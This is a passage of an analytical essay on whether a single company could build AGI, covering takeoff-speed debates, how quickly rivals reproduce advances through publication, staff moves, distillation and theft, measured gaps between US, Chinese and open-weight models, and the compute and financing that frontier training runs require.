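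A jump in ability may also be little evidence of who had the ideas behind it. A single company, DeepMind, built AlphaGo Zero, but Yudkowsky mentioned that the company had made good use of existing ideas such as residual networks, a design that makes very deep neural networks easier to train. Researchers at Microsoft had developed and published that design.

### When small steps add up to a jump

A reader of Hanson's blog raised the example of the atomic bomb. Scientists made many separate advances on the way to it, but for years the yield of the best available bomb stayed at zero. Once all the pieces worked together, the yield jumped to about 20 kilotons of TNT. Anyone who measured progress by yield would have seen one huge advance and missed the steady work in the laboratories.

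Yudkowsky also uses the bomb as an example, along with the Wright brothers' aeroplane. The blogger Scott Alexander summarises his reasoning in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which covers a later debate with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a more gradual takeoff. The Wrights succeeded by working out how to make a plane fly, not by enlarging one that couldn't, and Yudkowsky thinks AI will likewise change the world when someone finds out how to make machines truly intelligent. Even steady progress might not look steady to the public. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In the fifth year it goes from 8 to 24, and a minor journal reports better results on some test. In the seventh it goes from 73 to 219, and society is transformed.

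Christiano answers that people nearly always build a worse version of a thing before they build a good one, so an AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before one that is great at it. He also responds to Yudkowsky's favourite example, the jump from chimpanzees to humans. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or toolmaking, so a small change could unlock a lot of unused ability. Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, so there should be fewer such gains left to find.

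Alexander complains that both men choose whichever comparisons suit them, and history has enough inventions to support either side. But there is some direct evidence from the past few years. Language models were useful for translating and for completing lines of code well before they could do a day's work alone, and companies sold one version after another. This is closer to the gradual progress Christiano describes than to the sudden jump of a nuclear bomb. There could still be a threshold later, for example when AI can do research without human help.

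Such a threshold would not make a lone inventor much more likely to build AGI. A single government project built the atomic bomb, but it was huge and drew on decades of published physics by a great many people.

### One large investment, many cheap tasks

General-purpose models are a harder problem for Hanson's view, because he expected each kind of work to need many tools of its own, and a single product now has the kind of scope he associated with a whole economy. Suppose that automating one kind of work, such as translation or bookkeeping, costs $1 trillion each time because developers have to start from nothing. With $2 trillion, they can automate two kinds. Now suppose instead that training a general model costs $999 billion, and adapting it to each kind of work costs another $1 billion. Developers still automate only one kind with the first trillion, but they automate 1,000 more with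 the second.

The figures are invented, but developers work in roughly this way. They pre-train one model at great expense and then adapt it for much less, as Cognition did with Moonshot's open weights. Spending and effects can come in large jumps even when the ideas are small, because a general model may combine thousands of small improvements by many people, and its owner gets the benefit of all of them at once. The jump is less sudden than in the example, because models have become more general gradually. GPT-3 could do more kinds of work than GPT-2, and GPT-4 more than GPT-3.

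### Whose expectations language models bore out

Yudkowsky was right that a fairly simple design could learn a wide range of skills. In the original debate, Hanson thought highly of Cyc, a project whose staff had spent decades entering facts about the world by hand, while Yudkowsky gave it almost no chance. Language models are now far more capable than Cyc. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, commented under Yudkowsky's post that much of the post applied equally to GPT-2 and GPT-3, which used a standard Transformer and a great deal of compute to beat more specialised programs. Their success is close to the second earthquake Hanson had asked for, and this time the systems were not narrow.

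Hanson was right that progress would depend on computing power and on the knowledge people had already built up. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as clever as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, and perhaps on one from 1996. He also expected AI projects to use such different designs that an improvement to one would hardly help another. Hanson thought that designs would converge, as they had in other technologies, and that improvements would then spread. Nearly all leading models are now variants of the Transformer, so a better way to train one can often help with the rest. This supports Hanson's view that useful ideas would spread between projects, although he was wrong about what those ideas would be.

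Yudkowsky later said that reality had turned out to be even further to his side of the debate than his own position, since systems had begun to generalise with so little design work. But neither man foresaw that developers would write a fairly short training program and that the training would produce the skills from human text. Yudkowsky expected the skills to come from deep insights into how reasoning works, and Hanson from thousands of modules and facts that people would have to supply.

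The finished network may well contain thousands of separate skills, as Hanson would expect. But a larger training run or a better training method improves nearly all of them at once, including translation, law and programming. So the need for many modules doesn't imply, as Hanson argues, that no single project could build AGI. This doesn't settle whether a single project could have come up with the training method.

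### Making every advance or assembling them

Suppose AGI needs k advances, and one group has the same probability s of being the one to make each. If the advances are independent, the group has probability s^k of making them all. With s = 0.3, which would be impressive for any one group, that is 30% for one advance, 9% for two and about 0.2% for five. For ten, Yudkowsky's 2011 guess at the number of insights needed, it is about 1 in 170,000. To have an even chance of making all five advances, a group would need an 87% chance of making each one.

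Assuming independence makes the task look harder than it is, since a group that makes one advance is probably good at making others. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the group is exceptional and makes each advance with probability 0.8, and that otherwise the probability is only 0.05. The average is still 0.3, but the chance that the group makes all five advances rises from 0.2% to 11%. There is still an 89% chance that somebody else makes at least one of them.

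A company can use an advance it did not make if the inventor publishes it, sells it or joins the company, so none of these numbers is the chance that one company builds AGI. Suppose the group learns of a share p of others' advances early enough to use them. The probability that it has any given advance is then s + (1 − s)p. With s = 0.3 and p = 0.95, that is 96.5%, and the group has an 84% chance of having all five. If only half of the others' advances reach it, the chance of having all five falls to 12%. Openness therefore matters much more than the group's own inventiveness. Rivals benefit from openness in the same way, and several of them may have all five advances at once.

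Lu and colleagues count three major breakthroughs in modern AI over 14 years, and no single organisation made all three. The first was AlexNet, an image-recognition program from the University of Toronto in 2012. The second was the Transformer, which came from Google. The third was large language models, which OpenAI did much to develop from the Transformer. One of OpenAI's founders, Sutskever, had worked on AlexNet. Every frontier developer now uses what it needs from these advances.

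This way of working needs a supply of other people's ideas, and Lu and colleagues think that success is reducing that supply. They treated each noun that appears regularly in computer science abstracts as an idea, and tracked when ideas came into use and disappeared. Each breakthrough brought a burst of new ideas, but the number in use later fell below the level that the field had seemed able to support, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. Nouns are a crude measure of ideas, and the period since 2022 is too short to judge. AI's abilities have also kept growing quickly while the field's vocabulary narrowed. But if the next breakthrough needs an approach that hardly anyone works on today, a frontier developer may have to get it from researchers outside the mainstream, perhaps from a small laboratory like Sutton's.

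### AGI as a collection of systems

All of this assumes that AGI will be one system. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, suggests that AGI may first appear as a network of agents, none of which is an AGI by itself. They call this patchwork AGI. In their example, a customer wants a report on a company's finances. One agent plans the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts revenue and profit from them, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The first then puts the report together. If networks like this could handle enough kinds of work, there would be an AGI that nobody had set out to build, and it would be more a "state of affairs" than an entity.

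Tomašev and colleagues expect costs to make this more likely. The strongest model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses use cheaper ones that are good enough. Standard protocols let agents from different makers find one another and exchange work. The network might gain abilities slowly, or suddenly if someone introduced a much better orchestrator, the program that divides up the work. People might not notice at first, so the researchers suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone.

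This resembles Hanson's picture, with agents in place of modules. Part of the case for it has weakened since 2025. Tomašev and colleagues relied on the fact that most models then could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. The best models now often complete a person's full day of work alone, so one agent could write the whole financial report. The cost argument still holds, because using a very capable model for simple jobs wastes money.

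University of Pennsylvania philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) that deep discoveries are more likely to come from a varied team of AI agents than from one superintelligent agent. Any single way of thinking gets stuck at some point, and a colleague who thinks differently may be able to continue. They cite a mathematical result by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which varied groups outperform groups of the best individuals on sufficiently difficult problems. Varied groups are also slower to settle on a wrong answer. For example, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid for decades, until a few researchers who kept looking for bacteria proved them wrong.

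Many current models already have components called "experts", and the software sends each piece of text to some of them. Singer and Garzino Demo do not count this as a team. The experts learn together, from the same data and towards the same goal, so they tend to share blind spots. Asking one model to criticise its own work has a similar weakness. If a gap in its training data caused a mistake, the model will probably miss that mistake when it checks its work.

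They offer no experiments with AI teams, and their evidence comes mostly from mathematical models and the history of human science. It is therefore uncertain how much variety helps AI agents, especially when most of them have learned from much the same text. A single model, if strong enough, might also discover more than a varied team of weaker ones.

Even if both papers are right, AGI could still come from one company. Singer and Garzino Demo describe three ways to make agents differ, and two of them work with copies of a single model. A developer can add randomness to the copies' choices, or instruct one to reason like an economist and another like a political theorist. Only the third way, using different training data or a different type of network, requires more than one model, and a large company can train several. Tomašev and colleagues also allow for a network of copies, which might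 work together more easily. The thousand agents that worked on Fermat's Last Theorem all ran on one Anthropic model, Fable 5.2.

A patchwork would have many makers only if different organisations supplied the models and the orchestrator. Even then, Tomašev and colleagues warn, whoever has the best orchestrator could gather an outsized share of the network's computing power and profits. They propose taxes on excessive accumulation to prevent this.

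## How quickly rivals reproduce an advance

A company and its rivals can use other people's ideas to build AGI only if they hear of them in time. LeCun, who denies that anyone will "discover the secret to AGI", said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 that any breakthrough soon reaches the rest of the industry. Once rivals see that something works, he said, they know it is worth paying to find out how. Engineers also take what they know to new employers, and he attributes Silicon Valley's success to this constant exchange.

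The longer rivals take to reproduce an advance, the less their copying limits a front-runner. A rival has to hear of the advance, work out how to repeat it and then train a model that uses it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives three months as an example of how long a training run might take, and the leader moves further ahead in the meantime. So even a rival that learned every detail on the day of a release would be a few months behind.

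### Publication and the Transformer

Google's researchers published the Transformer in June 2017, in enough detail for others to build one. OpenAI released its first GPT model, which used the design, a year later, and ChatGPT in November 2022. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023. Copying the design was easy, but it took years to find out how much a very large Transformer could do when trained on enough text. OpenAI bet on training such large models earlier and more heavily than Google did. To keep up, a rival therefore has to judge which published advances matter, and even the company that made an advance can misjudge its importance.

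OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4, released in March 2023, and left the model's size, design details and training data out of its technical report. GPT-4 then topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, for about a year. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). It is hard to say how much secrecy helped GPT-4 keep its lead, since rivals also needed money and chips to train anything similar.

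### Knowing that something is possible

Rivals appear to have taken longer than three months to reproduce AlphaGo, LeCun's own example of fast copying. He said others had done it within that time, without much detailed information. DeepMind published a full paper on AlphaGo in January 2016. That November, the Japanese program Zen, which its developers had rebuilt with deep neural networks, still lost a three-game match to the veteran champion Cho Chikun. AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017. Working from DeepMind's description of the method, LeCun's colleagues at Facebook released a program based on the same approach, ELF OpenGo, between six and seven months later, in May 2018. It beat four of the world's top 30 players 14–0.

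Epoch AI describes a similar delay for AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months, although little about it was public. Knowing that an advance is possible makes it easier to justify the cost of trying to reproduce it. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record many people thought was out of reach until someone broke it.

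The effect was stronger with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. It hid the models' raw reasoning from users and described their training only in general terms. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on many tests, and published the model's weights and a description of its training method. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations, and guesses that o1 took about ten times as many.

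R1 was only partly a copy of o1, though. DeepSeek had published GRPO, the reinforcement learning method it used for R1, in February 2024, seven months before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1. DeepSeek and OpenAI had already been working in the same direction, and DeepSeek learned from o1 that this direction was right.

The release of R1 made the method public. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that some Chinese companies began building such models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many needed just six months to come close to the best open-weight models. The lead at the top of the field also changed quickly. On Epoch AI's index, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed o1 on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 passed Gemini 16 days later.

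Rivals may match a model's test scores sooner than they match its usefulness. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody did economically valuable work with R1. They think open-weight models became good enough for many paid coding tasks only in the summer of 2026, with Kimi K3 from Moonshot and GLM 5.3 from Z.ai, both Chinese companies.

Followers can also use less compute. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* suggests that the compute needed to reach a score others have already reached may fall 60-fold in a year. One commenter found a 16- to 26-fold fall more reasonable, but agreed that the estimate of threefold was too low. Followers still have to work out a good deal for themselves. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training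 runs.

### Staff who change employer

All eight of the Transformer's inventors had left Google by 2023. One, Łukasz Kaiser, went to OpenAI, and others founded companies. Someone who has worked on a training run knows which ideas failed as well as which one succeeded. Papers seldom report the failures, so a company that hires that person can skip months of experiments.

But staff do not move equally in all directions. Epoch AI found that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Zilan Qian, reports that of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. The exceptions include Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at Tencent. So staff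 moves do more to keep American companies level with one another than to help Chinese companies catch up. These figures don't measure what the people who left knew, however, and one well-placed researcher may matter more than dozens of others.

### Weights, distillation and theft

When a developer publishes a model's weights, others can have the model as soon as they download it. The files also show how the network is built, but not how the developer chose the data or trained the model, so a company that downloads them may still be unable to build the next one. Running a model of a given ability also gets cheaper over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

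Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and a rival can do it without access to the stronger model's weights. The rival sends the stronger model many thousands of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. DeepSeek openly used answers from its R1 model to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen series. Epoch AI reports that the version with 32 billion weights scored 94.3% on a set of mathematics problems, against 97.3% for R1, and 62.1% on hard science questions, against 71.5%. The version with 1.5 billion weights scored 83.9% in mathematics but only 33.8% in science, which suggests that narrow skills are much easier to copy than broad knowledge.

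Distilling a model takes little text. Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, 1/2,500 of the 10 trillion that LeCun gave as a typical pre-training set, though the model that learns from them must already be pre-trained. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens of text. Epoch AI doubts that distillation can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, because a model must also learn from its own trial and error to reason well in many settings.

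On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters later reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks that July. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that China's embassy called accusations that Moonshot had used distillation attacks and restricted American chips "entirely unfounded". Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models.

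People also disagree about how much distillation helps. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Heffernan cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that America's 16-fold advantage in training compute would give it a lead of about 13 months without distillation, and that distillation cuts this lead roughly in half. The estimate overstates distillation's effect if some of the reduction comes from efficient methods that Chinese developers found themselves, such as GRPO.

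Theft can transfer either ideas or a finished model. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing more than 500 confidential files about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres. Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted them publicly online. A thief who copied the weights of a frontier model would match years of work in a day, at least until the next model came out. Successful thieves have good reason to keep quiet, so nobody knows how much theft contributes to the spread of ideas.

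### Two mathematical results in the autumn of 2026

Twice in the autumn of 2026, AI models from rival companies solved identical or closely related problems within weeks of each other. Both cases can be traced almost day by day.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, a point where its speed becomes infinite. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on related problems for almost a year. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that they used Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex heavily and had a breakthrough on 15 August.

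On 1 September researchers at OpenAI heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, and they set an unreleased model to work on all those still open. About 88 hours later its agents had a proof that a flow can develop a singularity when a smooth outside force acts on it. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours putting the proof into a form that a computer can check. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages about this problem and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that roughly 10,000 agents took part and that OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars. OpenAI announced the result on 8 September, and Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* noted that this was the second Millennium Prize Problem anyone had solved.

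Buckmaster and Alpöge hurriedly published their own results the same day. Buckmaster said he had asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts, and had received no answer. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work. It said anonymised data from the sessions was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it could not rule this out. It also pointed out that the two proofs differed a good deal.

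They also disagreed about credit. Buckmaster says OpenAI offered to let him write a paper about its result but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author, because he works for a competitor. Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher at the centre of the dispute, denied trying to take credit away from Alpöge and apologised for a remark about a rival's career, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, also made with much help from AI, that a singularity can form without any outside force. With Matei Coiculescu they proved the same for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.

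In 3-SAT, a standard computer science problem, the task is to decide whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis stated that, for some constant c above zero, every method needs at least about 2^(cn) steps on the hardest cases. Many proofs that other problems are hard relied on it. On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation found by its AI. Anthropic also posted one, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), where o(n) stands for an exponent that grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model had found the central algorithm without human input on 16 October, ten days earlier than OpenAI's release. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

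These cases are good evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic had models of similar strength. If one company had been far ahead, its rival would probably not have solved the same famous problem in the same month. The cases are weaker evidence that ideas spread quickly, because companies with similar models can reach the same result without learning from each other. Both companies' models were trained on much the same mathematical literature, and researchers at both tried them on the best-known open problems.

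The discoveries were not fully independent. OpenAI started its search because of a rumour, and Buckmaster and Alpöge had relied partly on OpenAI's models. Willison compares the episode with computer security, where hearing that a program has an unpatched flaw can be enough for someone to find it with AI agents. From a rumour, a company with a lot of compute can learn which problem to use it on, without learning any part of the solution.

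A new way to train AI would probably be harder to rediscover than a proof of a Millennium Prize Problem. Everyone can read the exact statement of the problem, and a computer can check a proposed proof in hours. A rival that hears of a better training method may not know what problem the method solves, and has to run expensive experiments to see whether its own version works.

### How far behind the others are

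The leading companies have similar scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the data Epoch AI published in May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that rate, Google and Anthropic were between two and three months behind OpenAI, and Meta was less than four. The order is uncertain because the plausible ranges overlap, from 155.8 to 167.5 for GPT-5.5 Pro and from 153.1 to 164.1 for Claude Opus 4.7.

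Epoch AI estimated that in the first five months of 2026 the best open-weight model trailed the best model overall by an average of four months. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model overall was not clearly better. It counted the two as level if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of recalculations from random samples of the test results. The average gap grows to six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score. The two were eight points apart on average, which is almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

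The same Chinese models can be described as four, six or seven months behind US ones, depending on how the gap is measured. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 explains that new models come out only every few weeks or months, so a trailing model rarely matches an earlier leading model exactly. Comparing it with the next model above or below makes the gap look too short or too long. He prefers to draw a smooth line through each side's results and measure the time between the lines.

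The choice of tests makes an even bigger difference. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), examined the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro using a method from school examinations. The method assumes that a model with ability θᵢ solves a task of difficulty δⱼ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)), and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, in this case for 35 models on 16 sets of tests. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 was level with American models about two months old. CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 scored 90% on widely used science questions, against 96% for the best American model, but 44% against 78% on an unpublished programming test. Unpublished tests are a better measure of ability because developers can train for the tests they know about.

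The UK government's AI Security Institute compared open-weight and closed models on hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It matched each open-weight model with a closed one that did about as well and counted the months between their releases. Epoch AI measured how far Chinese models had trailed American ones on its index since 2023, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a more recent figure for the gap between the two countries, based on dozens of tests.

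| Who trails whom | Measured by | Models or period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed, general ability | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| Open-weight behind closed, hacking | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight behind closed, hacking | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese behind American, general ability | Epoch AI | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
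| Chinese behind American, five fields | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| Chinese behind American, general ability | 80,000 Hours | Late 2026 | 6.5 months |

Some widely reported figures make the countries look closer. Stanford's AI Index put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). This figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Heffernan gives the scores as 1,503 and 1,464. Ratings of this kind have no natural zero, so a percentage difference means little. Under the usual Elo formula, a 39-point lead means voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Votes on short answers are also a poor test of whether a model can finish a long piece of work.

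The measured gap between rival models can depend heavily on the test, as it did for Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported on 17 July that Kimi K3 had beaten the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in Arena's test of web design. Six days later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it was far behind the strongest American models in hacking. The testers gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, while the strongest American models did so for 20 flaws on average.

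The gap may now be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as export controls limit their developers' chip supply and American companies crack down on distillation.

### What the laboratories keep to themselves

All these measurements cover models that outsiders can test, and the leading companies have become more secretive. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose about their models, fell from 58 to 40, according to Fudan University's summary of Stanford's 2026 report. Keeping a model internal hides even more than leaving details out of a paper, because rivals cannot distil the model or be encouraged by learning what it can do.

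A comparison of public models understates the real lead only if the leader holds its models back longer than the follower does. Suppose the public gap is four months, the leader waits three months before releasing a finished model, and the follower waits one. The real gap is 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 months. If both wait three months, the real gap is also four months. American companies probably wait longer, because they run lengthy safety tests and don't want to help competitors, while Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launch.

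There is only scattered evidence of how long the public waits for a model after its developer has it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, who used it to find and fix software flaws before the public could have it. Axios reports that the model OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes equations was already "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" in early September. If GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, was the finished version of that model, the public waited at least 11 weeks for it, and probably longer if it was not. Anthropic says that an unreleased research version of Claude proved a new bound related to the Riemann hypothesis after an employee who is not a mathematician asked it to try.

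These clues suggest that internal models are a few months ahead of those the public can use. If Chinese developers release their models at once, that lead could almost double the measured gap between the United States and China. The clues do not suggest that one American company is secretly far ahead of the others. The two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis are the nearest thing to a public comparison of unreleased models, and they put OpenAI and Anthropic within weeks of each other. Google did not take part, so its unreleased models are harder to place.

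## The money, chips and suppliers a frontier system needs

A rival that learns how a leading model works still has to train its own. Very few companies can afford to, and those few rely on others for most of their money, chips and data centres. Some people conclude from this dependence that no single company can build AGI.

### What a training run costs

Four numbers give a rough price for a training run: the arithmetic operations it needs, the operations a chip can do per second, the share of that speed the chip reaches in practice, and the chip's hourly rent. xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, the most of any run for which Epoch AI has a figure. An H100 chip can do 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. If it reaches 30% of that speed and rents for $2 an hour, the run takes 468 million chip-hours and costs about $940 million. Both assumptions are within the ranges that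 Denain and Wu (2026) use in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The same run would take more than 6,600 years on the eight H100s that Khandelwal and colleagues tested.

Companies that own their chips pay less than this. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates that count only each run's share of the hardware's purchase price, plus energy. By these estimates, the most expensive run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4. Developers rarely disclose what their newest models cost, and the compute used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the real maximum may be higher. In 2024 Epoch AI forecast runs of more than a billion dollars by 2027, which now looks about right.

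The final training run is also a small part of what a company spends on research compute. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. At that ratio, a company planning a $940 million run would need almost $10 billion for all its research compute.

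Followers should be able to skip some of these experiments and so put a larger share of their research compute spending into final training runs. Denain and Wu checked this using the published accounts of two Chinese companies. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year, about 23% of it on final runs, which fits the idea. Z.ai spent $216 million, about 12% of it on final runs, which is hardly more than OpenAI's share. The comparison is weak evidence because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error, but both Chinese companies were building competitive models on less than a twentieth of OpenAI's research budget.

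### Who has the compute

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, triple its budget for 2025. At OpenAI's 2026 rate, the $20 million that Carmack's company raised in 2022 would last three and a half hours, and the $3 billion that Safe Superintelligence raised would last about three weeks.

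In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. It converts their various chips into the number of H100s with the same computing power.

| Developer | H100 equivalents in use, December 2025 | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
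| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

Together the five used about 6 million H100 equivalents. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI puts the world total in operation at roughly 16 million. Much of the rest probably goes to choosing social media posts and advertisements, running open-weight models or serving smaller developers.

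Five cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone owned about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

These figures rule out universities and most start-ups, and are discouraging even for governments. BharatGen, India's state-backed AI programme, has 13,640 H100s, according to Analytics India Magazine. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using 128 times as much compute as those chips provide. A training run the size of Grok 4's would occupy all of BharatGen's chips for almost four years. If the largest runs kept growing at the recent rate, they would be hundreds of times bigger by then.

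Chips alone are not enough to put a company in the lead, though. Meta used almost as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, yet it is not among the three companies with the strongest public models. SpaceXAI built some of the world's largest data centres and now rents part of its capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google.

OpenAI and Anthropic are also taking a growing share of the total. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. Epoch AI calculates that continuing to quadruple their compute each year would then require spending on AI hardware to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which is possible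 only if AI greatly speeds up the whole economy.

### Raising the money

Anthropic's initial public offering shows how much capital a leading developer can now attract. In November 2026 it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, more than any earlier offering. All but about $2 billion went to the company. Seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares at the same price, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Google and Nvidia took $10 billion each, and AMD, Microsoft, Broadcom, Micron and the chip manufacturer TSMC took the rest.

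Anthropic needed little of this money to cover past losses. In the first nine months of 2026 it had revenue of $33.2 billion, spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure, and made an operating loss of $1.3 billion. At the end of June it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, having raised $141.1 billion since its founding. But it had committed to buy far more compute than it could yet afford. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* puts its purchase commitments and leases at more than $70 billion over the next 12 months and about $900 billion by 2045. The two share sales cover about an eighth of the $900 billion.

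Future customers will have to pay most of the remainder. Anthropic must order capacity years ahead and pay much of the bill whether or not those customers appear. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said early in 2026 that the company could go bankrupt if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of the year, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge that arose because the company had become more valuable, so most of the loss is not a sign of this danger.

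OpenAI depends more heavily on its investors. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reports that the company had $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Four such quarters would add up to a loss of almost $44 billion. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the same quarter, although Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* notes that the two companies have calculated revenue differently.

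Money does not seem to be the tightest limit on the leading companies. In August, Epoch AI concluded from a study of Anthropic's finances that a lack of money was unlikely to be the first thing to slow the growth of frontier compute. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has consistently had more demand than compute.

### From chipmaking machines to electricity

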